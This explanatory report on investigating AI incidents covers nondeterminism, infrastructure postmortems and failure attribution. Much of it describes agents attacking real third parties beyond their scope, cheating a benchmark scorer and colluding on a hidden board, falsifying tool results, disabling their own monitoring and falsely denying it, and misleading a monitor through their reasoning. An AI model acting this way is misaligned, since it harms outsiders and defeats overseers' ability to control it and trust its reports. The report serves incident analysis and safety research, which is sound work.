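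Even an exact copy of the inputs may not reproduce the output. Most services add some randomness when a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how much randomness is added. At zero, the model always picks the token it rates most probable, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

Sending a language model the same request again often doesn't produce the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight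 that he was born in "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it then gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

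A machine that always adds numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone wouldn't make answers vary. But a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, a number that an ordinary log of the conversation wouldn't include.

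The rounding error is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. Every later token builds on that choice, and in an agent, the difference could end up in a tool call. The log should also include the number and type of graphics processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, found that these also affect the answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

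Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, software for running models.

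This mode helps an investigation only if it was on when the failure happened. Turning it on afterwards makes the replays match one another, but they may not match the original run. The overhead is easier to justify for an agent that approves large payments than for a general chatbot.

Without a log that allows an exact replay, investigators have to compare how often the failure occurs under different conditions. Suppose the agent requests €240 in 96 of 100 replays with the March policy and in 2 of 100 with the new one. The March policy is clearly responsible, even though no single replay proves it. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

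### One prompt change and three overlapping bugs

Two cases from 2025 show how much the time to attribution can vary. On 14 May, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said publicly that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3.15am Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process, so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic.

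Public attribution came less than two days after onset. xAI has not described its search in detail, but a dated history of the prompt would have made it easy, because the strange replies started soon after the change. The company publicly traced the failure to a version of the prompt but didn't name the person responsible. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders check the wording if the published prompt is the one in use.

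Anthropic's case took much longer. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. In late August, a misconfiguration made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip), and models sometimes excluded the most probable token when selecting the next one.

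The first bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems and did not immediately suspect the traffic change.

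Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident page, gives dates for the later steps. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, described two of the bugs on 9 September, and announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes of the reported problems. The last announcement came 14 days after complaints jumped and 38 days after the first bug began.

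A made-up example shows why the first bug was hard to see and which record would have helped. Suppose 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones lead to complaints. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5%, or about 1.03%, which hardly anyone would notice. With 16% misrouted, it is 1.64%, which is hard to miss. If each complaint records which server produced the answer, an analyst can find a group of servers with five times the complaint rate of the others, even while the overall rate looks normal.

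The compiler fault was even harder to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. An older workaround had also hidden the fault from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround in August. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but restored the earlier code there to contain the problem, without confirming the cause.

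Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers couldn't freely examine conversations that might have helped them reproduce the bugs. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly when users haven't submitted them as feedback.

Logging explains only part of the difference between the two cases. Grok's failure had one cause, started suddenly and appeared in public replies. Anthropic's failure had three causes with different symptoms, and most of the evidence was in private conversations. Anthropic's investigation would probably have been slower even with excellent logs.

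A later case supports this, because it involved changes Anthropic had made deliberately and could look up. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it every turn. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic began investigating in early March and had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

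The bug in the second change took more than a week to find and confirm. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only on internal servers, made it hard to reproduce, so engineers testing the product often didn't see what customers saw. With a log of the exact build and experiments behind each session, engineers could see such differences. For the third change, Anthropic did a replay with one record altered, as in the swap of refund policies. It removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and found that the new instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

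Users can also keep records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit of the decline that used 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Such logs can show when an agent's behaviour changed, but only the provider can match that date to a change on its own servers.

### Privacy, storage and the cost of reading

A full trace of the refund contains the customer's name, address and purchases, and perhaps a complaint about something private. Removing these details protects the customer but can also remove the evidence needed to explain a failure. For example, if an agent pays the wrong person because two customers have the same surname, investigators will not be able to see that cause in a log without names.

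One compromise is to delete the conversation sooner than the rest of the trace. The shop might keep messages and documents for six months, and tool calls, versions and permissions for two years. After six months, an investigator could still establish that the agent requested €240 under a €250 limit, but not that it had read the wrong policy, unless the shop archives old policies separately, which raises no privacy problem.

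Another approach is to have software check everything and people read very little. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its own staff use, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of traffic. It examines full conversations, including the models' reasoning and tool calls, and passes only suspicious cases to people. Employees using a company tool can expect some monitoring, but customers may object even if no person sees their messages.

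Anthropic's restrictions on its engineers' access to private conversations seem worth keeping, even though they delay investigations. Removing them would expose millions of conversations all year to shorten an occasional investigation. Asking affected users for permission, and making it easy for them to send in a bad conversation, would avoid much of the delay.

Storing logs costs less than reviewing them. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping the 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) in OpenAI's review would cost about $1 million a month, or $33,000 a day. The review itself costs more than $500,000 a day, at least 15 times as much.

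The gap between storage and reading costs can be wider for a text-only service. A million conversations a day at 100 kilobytes each add up to 36.5 terabytes in a year, which would cost about $730 a month to store at the same price. If each conversation contains 25,000 tokens and a cheap model costs ten cents per million tokens, reading every conversation once would cost $2,500 a day.

Logs shorten detection only if someone reads them. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on bushfires. The company found this in its records only on 29 September, at least 91 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The site cites a Guardian report that attributed the gap between this disclosure and the one about Medicare to the volume of data.

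The alternative is to read the records as they arrive. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that constant monitoring of agent logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). This has overhead too, which OpenAI put at about 20% of computing power for its new safety monitoring, Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). But a company that skips the monitoring may have to read the same records in a hurry after the harm has happened.

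### Finding the faulty step automatically

More detailed logs take people longer to read, so researchers have tried to automate the work of tracing failures to their source. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent AI systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

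The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Models identified the agent more accurately when shown the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they went through the log one step at a time. Later in 2025, a method called Abduct, Act, Predict raised step accuracy to about 47% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 29% on its hand-built ones. It has the model work out how a corrected step would have changed the outcome.

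Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. In a small example from its Claude Code investigation, Anthropic gave two of its models the code change that contained the reasoning bug, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than a real investigation because Anthropic had already picked out the right change.

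The benchmark also assumes that the decisive step is in the log. In the refund case, a method could correctly point to the policy search and still miss the indexing job that had failed weeks earlier.

Meta's Diviner system searches more widely for the causes of faults in the infrastructure behind the company's recommendations and rankings. It has supported investigations of several thousand incidents. A lead agent proposes competing hypotheses and sends other agents to test them against measurements, recent changes and configurations. A hypothesis can be based on past incidents, but only current evidence counts as support for it. People decide how to respond to the findings.

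Ghosh and colleagues report a median of 7 minutes to a first useful hypothesis and about 15 minutes to a final conclusion; 95% of investigations reached one within 24 minutes. Among the cases they scored, Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% and usefully narrowed the search in 60%.

More than half of the scored conclusions missed the exact cause, so a conclusion reached in 15 minutes can't be assumed to be an explanation. The real success rate may be lower, because the scoring left out incidents without a reliably established cause, which are likely to include the hardest ones. The times and accuracy figures also come from different sets of incidents, so they don't show whether the fast conclusions were correct.

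*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) compares two systems that each took about 40 seconds to analyse a simulated outage. One produced usable recommendations in every trial and the other in 1.7% of them, a difference that measuring time alone would miss. The study is weak evidence about which design is better because it used one scenario and a very small model, and it judged correctness by counting words shared with a reference answer.

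Timing for Diviner starts when the system accepts an alert, which can be long after the failure began or before anyone at Meta has opened an incident. Meta recently began launching Diviner on earlier, noisier alerts, and in 40% of matched cases its output was ready before an investigation triggered by the incident would have begun. If detection is dated from the opening of the incident, the time to attribution in those cases is negative. The earlier start helps engineers, but it doesn't mean the analysis got faster.

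Teams that had added their own diagnostic knowledge to Diviner took about 52% less time to get from detection to mitigation in incidents where engineers used it. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in staffing or kinds of incident may account for part of the reduction. A controlled test on past incidents gives firmer evidence. Diviner scored 11 percentage points higher at finding the exact cause than an ordinary agent with the same underlying model, and took about half as long.

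Diviner looks for failed machines, bad configurations and faulty code, not for why a model behaves as it does. A system that does this well might have helped with Anthropic's routing error but not with the Medicare agent's decision to enter the portal. Diviner did worse in the categories closest to AI development, finding the exact cause in 38% of failures involving the release of new models and 25% of those involving experiments, compared with 55% of infrastructure and network failures. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these differences partly to missing records. To trace a failure to a newly released model, Diviner would need a log that connects each version with the requests it served.

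## How a model's behaviour is explained after a failure

A good log can show that nothing was wrong with the documents, tools or servers and that the model itself chose the harmful step, but someone then has to explain why it did. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Agents working on a hacking exercise had begun to act against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*. On 23 October, 87 days after detection, it published its study of why the worst of these cases happened, and part of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

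During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The model had written that the maintainer was simulated. The obvious explanation, that it attacked because it believed this, held up poorly when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

### Three questions in one "why"

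"Why did the model attack?" can be about what the model had read, what happened inside it, or how its developer trained it. For the AISI case, the table gives a possible answer to each version of the question and an experiment that could prove that answer wrong.

| Question | Possible answer | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What in the input triggered the behaviour? | The model had read things that made the maintainer look simulated | Add evidence that the maintainer is real and see whether the attacks stop |
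| What happened inside the model? | It registered that the maintainer was real but built a case for carrying on | Suppress that internal signal and see whether the behaviour changes |
| What in training produced the tendency? | Training rewarded finishing the task, whatever the evidence | Train a second copy without those rewards and compare the two |

All three answers could be true at once, but they lead to different remedies. Testers would rewrite their exercises in response to the first, monitors would have something to look for based on the second, and the developer would change its training in response to the third.

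An explanation at any of these levels should predict new cases, and changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour. The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, whether a model writes that its target is simulated might predict its attacks very well. But if better evidence changes what the model writes and it attacks just as often, the writing did not cause the attacks.

### Rerunning the task with one thing changed

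When an agent's record of its work grows too long to process, software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing reached the internet. For each model, they ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225.

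Adding clarifications did not make Mythos 5's attacks rarer, though it should have if the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. The model continued the attack in every trial even with all 16 clarifications in place. Yet with only about four, it would usually say, if asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person.

An attack rate of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three attacks concerning, but the other 22 trials are also informative because they show that an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, after 16 facts about the maintainer had stopped none.

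Anthropic ran similar experiments on a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 also attacked outside systems during a hacking exercise. At the point where the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. The experiment is close to an ideal test of whether the stated belief drove the behaviour, because the belief changed a lot without changing the behaviour.

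Anthropic also suspected that the model kept going largely because it had already started, and this explanation did better. To test it, researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
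| No reminder | 0% |

The same pattern appeared in two other incidents involving different models, so this account has passed a version of both tests. It also suggests an easy remedy, repeating the limits of the task throughout a long job, but it doesn't explain why the model started behaving this way.

Failures that look alike can have different explanations. In one of those other incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated. In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack.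 It attacked much less often when there were clues that it did not have permission.

Putting a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a stronger intervention than giving it evidence to interpret, so the difference in results does not show that belief mattered for the research model and not for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original route in every rerun where a line of output stated flatly that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

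Reruns can start midway, which saves a lot of time when the original runs took 10 to 34 hours each. But the model then starts with its earlier misconduct already in its context, and some of what it does next may simply continue that misconduct.

AISI wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour extended beyond one transcript. In each, a model had failed at a hacking exercise and might attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, and five of the other seven models did so at least once, so the behaviour was not limited to the original incident. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason given in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. For newer Anthropic models, it was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

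Newer models may have behaved better because they have improved, or because they more often suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model respects its limits) in only 2% of runs, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the team left it out of the main incident experiments. A rerun can explain a failure only if the model treats it much as it treated the original. This will become harder to achieve as models get better at spotting simulations.

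### What the model wrote at the time

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators usually start with this text because it is already in the log and takes minutes to read, but it can mislead them.

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written that they were. By 9 September the company had withdrawn the claim, writing that it should have avoided strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If time-to-explanation were measured up to the first published account, the measurement would have ended 41 days too early and on a wrong explanation.

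The correction came from a comparison showing that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence from real systems but generally didn't during the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

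Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date, on the grounds that 2026 was in the future.

All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the task continue, which the team calls "motivated reasoning". This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments saying so were less likely to seem clearly invalid. A fairer test would also include a simulated maintainer and count the bad arguments that the maintainer was real. The comparison between models is harder to dismiss, since Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

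Experiments on simpler tasks had already shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Those models are old now, and the incidents of 2026 add a different problem. Mythos 5 wrote at length about the relevant question, whether its surroundings were real, but answered it poorly.

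Asking a model to explain its behaviour after a failure is quick, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when it was promised that its reply was a private note. In AISI's experiments, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

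A model's statements about itself don't predict its behaviour well either. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not proceed against real targets. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued with the task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Strictly speaking, this was consistent with its answers, but anyone who relied on those answers to predict its next step would have been wrong.

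The same reasoning can also delay detection. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor should probably assess the actions before it reads the reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal state doesn't depend on what it writes. For each token, the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature, and may find that one responds to Texas and another to doubt.

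An attribution graph estimates which features influenced one another as a model produced an output. Anthropic's best-known example, from 2025, uses a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. Researchers tested this causal explanation by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento, as predicted.

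In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic said that understanding the graph of a model's internal steps took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and its researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one incident, an internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens debating whether its internet was real. At two hours for every 50 tokens, analysing that debate would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Nobody would analyse it all this way, but the figure gives an idea of how much larger an incident can be than a laboratory example.

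By 2026 Anthropic had a faster tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. It can go through a whole transcript without a person having to interpret each feature. In the Mythos 5 incident, 234 actions came with explicit references to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions suggested that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool measures how strongly activations resemble those that usually precede a given word. It detected words of uncertainty slightly more often where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable passages (8.2%).

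Anthropic rightly treats these results as weak. It acknowledges that the tool's paragraphs can be made up. They can also be true but uninformative. In 4% of the answers in which the model said its actions were harmless, the tool repeatedly reported something like "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing such a justification at the time, so the tool may only have described the text.

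As a control, the company also compared answers in which the research model carried on with answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in the first group and did not appear reliably in the second. If the second group was only the remaining 15 of the 225 answers, the comparison is very weak evidence, since a signal with a 5% rate would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

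Even a reliable reading that found doubt inside a model wouldn't establish that the doubt affected anything. For that second test, researchers would have to strengthen or suppress the signal, as they did with Texas, and see whether the model then stopped. For now, these tools are more useful for deciding what to test than for establishing why a model acted.

### Going back to training

Some methods try to link an output directly to the training examples behind it. The simplest looks for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to search the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's open models and find passages that appear word for word in an answer. That may be all an investigator needs for an invented quotation or a leaked address. But a match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, and a model can learn a habit from thousands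 of texts without repeating any of them.

Influence functions aim at the cause itself. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more:

change in the output's log-probability ≈ −ε · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ε is the extra weight on the example. ∇f describes how the output's log-probability changes as the model's parameters change, and ∇L does the same for the model's error on the example. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the parameters would move.

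Suppose a model has a single parameter. Raising it increases the output's log-probability at a rate of 3 and the error on a training example at a rate of 0.4, and the curvature is 2. Giving the example more weight lowers the parameter by 0.4/2 = 0.2 per unit of weight, which lowers the log-probability by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the example made this output less likely.

A real model has billions of parameters, so H is far too large to compute exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that worked for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The method needs the weights and the training data, so normally only the provider can use it.

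Both methods suit behaviour learned from documents. An agent's persistence may instead come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Investigators then need to examine the model's own attempts and find which ones the training rewarded.

Anthropic therefore searched Mythos 5's training episodes and found that in about 0.025% of them, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which in training was true. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on. This counts against the explanation that training rewarded the excuse and the model carried it into the real world, because rewarded behaviour would be expected to become more common.

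Comparing two training runs was more successful. Anthropic had built a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the process, adding a broader set of such tasks. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

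This is the best-tested training explanation for any of these incidents, because researchers changed the supposed cause and got the expected effect. It identifies a contributing cause, and the company says it found no single root cause. There is also reason to doubt that biased reasoning, which the test measures, made Mythos 5 dangerous.

| Model | Biased reasoning (mean score) | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's simulation | Attempted delivery in AISI's simulation |
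|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5–4.7 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

Opus 4.8 reasoned slightly worse than Mythos 5 on this scale and did harm about half as often in Anthropic's simulation. Mythos 5's greater capability might explain the difference, since practical obstacles seem to have stopped Opus 4.8 more often than scruples did. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room in 153 of AISI's 200 trials, so its 8% may be too low. The last two columns count different acts, which explains some of the large gap between them. Mythos 5 has a much higher figure in both, but neither column is a reliable estimate of how often a model would do this at work.

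Anthropic has also produced the behaviour on purpose. Its researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat more readily on its tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rewarding cheating can evidently cause this kind of failure, but determining whether it did so at OpenAI would require evidence about OpenAI's training.

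### Auditing games

None of these cases has a known correct explanation to check against, so nobody can be sure how often the methods succeed. Auditing games provide one, because one group deliberately trains a model to have a hidden tendency. Other people, who don't know what it is, then try to discover it within a time limit.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the first well-known game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the systems that rated its answers, including quirks such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

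Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result matches the situation of a deployer that rents its model. It also slightly overstates how well internal analysis works, because the model had learned its objective largely from documents describing the quirks, and a team that could search the training data had a good chance of finding them. If a model had learned persistence from rewards, there would be no such documents to find.

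Software has since taken over some of the work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. At 13%, most of the answers are wrong, so somebody still has to test them, which may take longer than producing them. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its main lesson is that tools that did well by themselves often failed to help the agent using them, which is discouraging for anyone counting on better tools.

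These games are the closest thing to a timed test of explanation, since all players start at the same time and a correct answer exists. They are still easier than an incident in one important way, because the players know that something is wrong and that it has a single cause, which somebody put there.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack shows what outside investigators can establish in a short time. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the report's opening as reposted by beSpacific (2026), and published the report on 26 August.

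OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking benchmark, and that some 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. The most common aim in their written reasoning was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to get the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for cheating.

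This answer to the first question, about what triggered the behaviour, is specific and easy to test. If it is right, agents that know there is no such check should have much less reason to attack. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The explanation therefore rests mostly on what the agents wrote, which is the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

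More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. Those the investigators saw were crude, easy-to-notice trials, and they found no successful tampering with the source records for the period. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on AI to read it, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced roughly 5% of the activity. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

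METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover how effective the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were, or activity outside that week, although agents had been using such boards in training since May. The third question, about what in training had produced the tendency, remained open. The Decoder reported that, the week after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further. It runs for an initial eight weeks and includes access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incidents.

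Sometimes nobody can explain a model's behaviour. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

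That admission is more useful than a guess would have been, because the incident still counts as unexplained and its time-to-explanation keeps increasing. The over-persistence explanation could also be tested. An agent that is merely over-persistent should interfere with monitoring only when the monitoring gets in its way. If it also interferes when nothing is blocking the task, this benign explanation becomes less likely. Over-persistence also explains the false denial less well than it explains the interference.

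### Where to stop

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals and other complex systems, thought it was a mistake to look for a single cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), he argued that such systems have many defences, so a disaster requires several faults together, each harmless alone. On this view, calling one fault the root cause reflects a wish to blame something more than an understanding of the accident.

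Several factors contributed to Anthropic's incidents. A misconfiguration connected the exercises to the internet. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the usual safeguards were off, as is standard for such tests. The released version of Mythos 5 had missed training that would probably have restrained it, and the pre-release checks had never combined an unsolvable task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Changing any one of these factors might have prevented the worst incident, so several would count as causes under a test that changes one factor and checks whether the behaviour changes.

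Cook's argument is a good reason to stop looking for a single cause. It is less helpful for deciding when an investigation is over, because there is always another contributing factor, and each has causes of its own. A workable rule is to time each of the three questions separately. The clock for a question stops once an explanation has predicted cases not used to produce it, and changing the factor it names has changed the behaviour by an amount fixed beforehand. Under that rule, 87 days were enough for AISI to reject one explanation of what triggered the attack. The clock for the training question was still running, because Järviniemi and colleagues could only hypothesise that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish. They lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

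Without such a rule, an organisation will be inclined to stop at the first fault that is quick to find and belongs to somebody else. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and the misconfiguration was in an outside partner's test environment. Fixing it would have prevented those incidents, but using it to explain the model's behaviour implied that Mythos 5 would leave outsiders alone unless somebody mistakenly connected it to the internet and told it that it was offline. AISI had connected its agents deliberately, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI had discovered that incident two days before Anthropic published its July account.

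## Reporting deadlines and when they start to run

Several laws give an organisation a fixed number of hours or days to report a serious failure, even if no one can explain it yet. Most of these deadlines start only when the organisation knows about the failure, so they can shorten the time between detection and notification but don't limit time-to-detection.

The law often lets companies decide whether and when to report an AI incident. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no U.S. federal law clearly requires a developer to report an agent that has broken out of its test environment. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

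### The rules side by side

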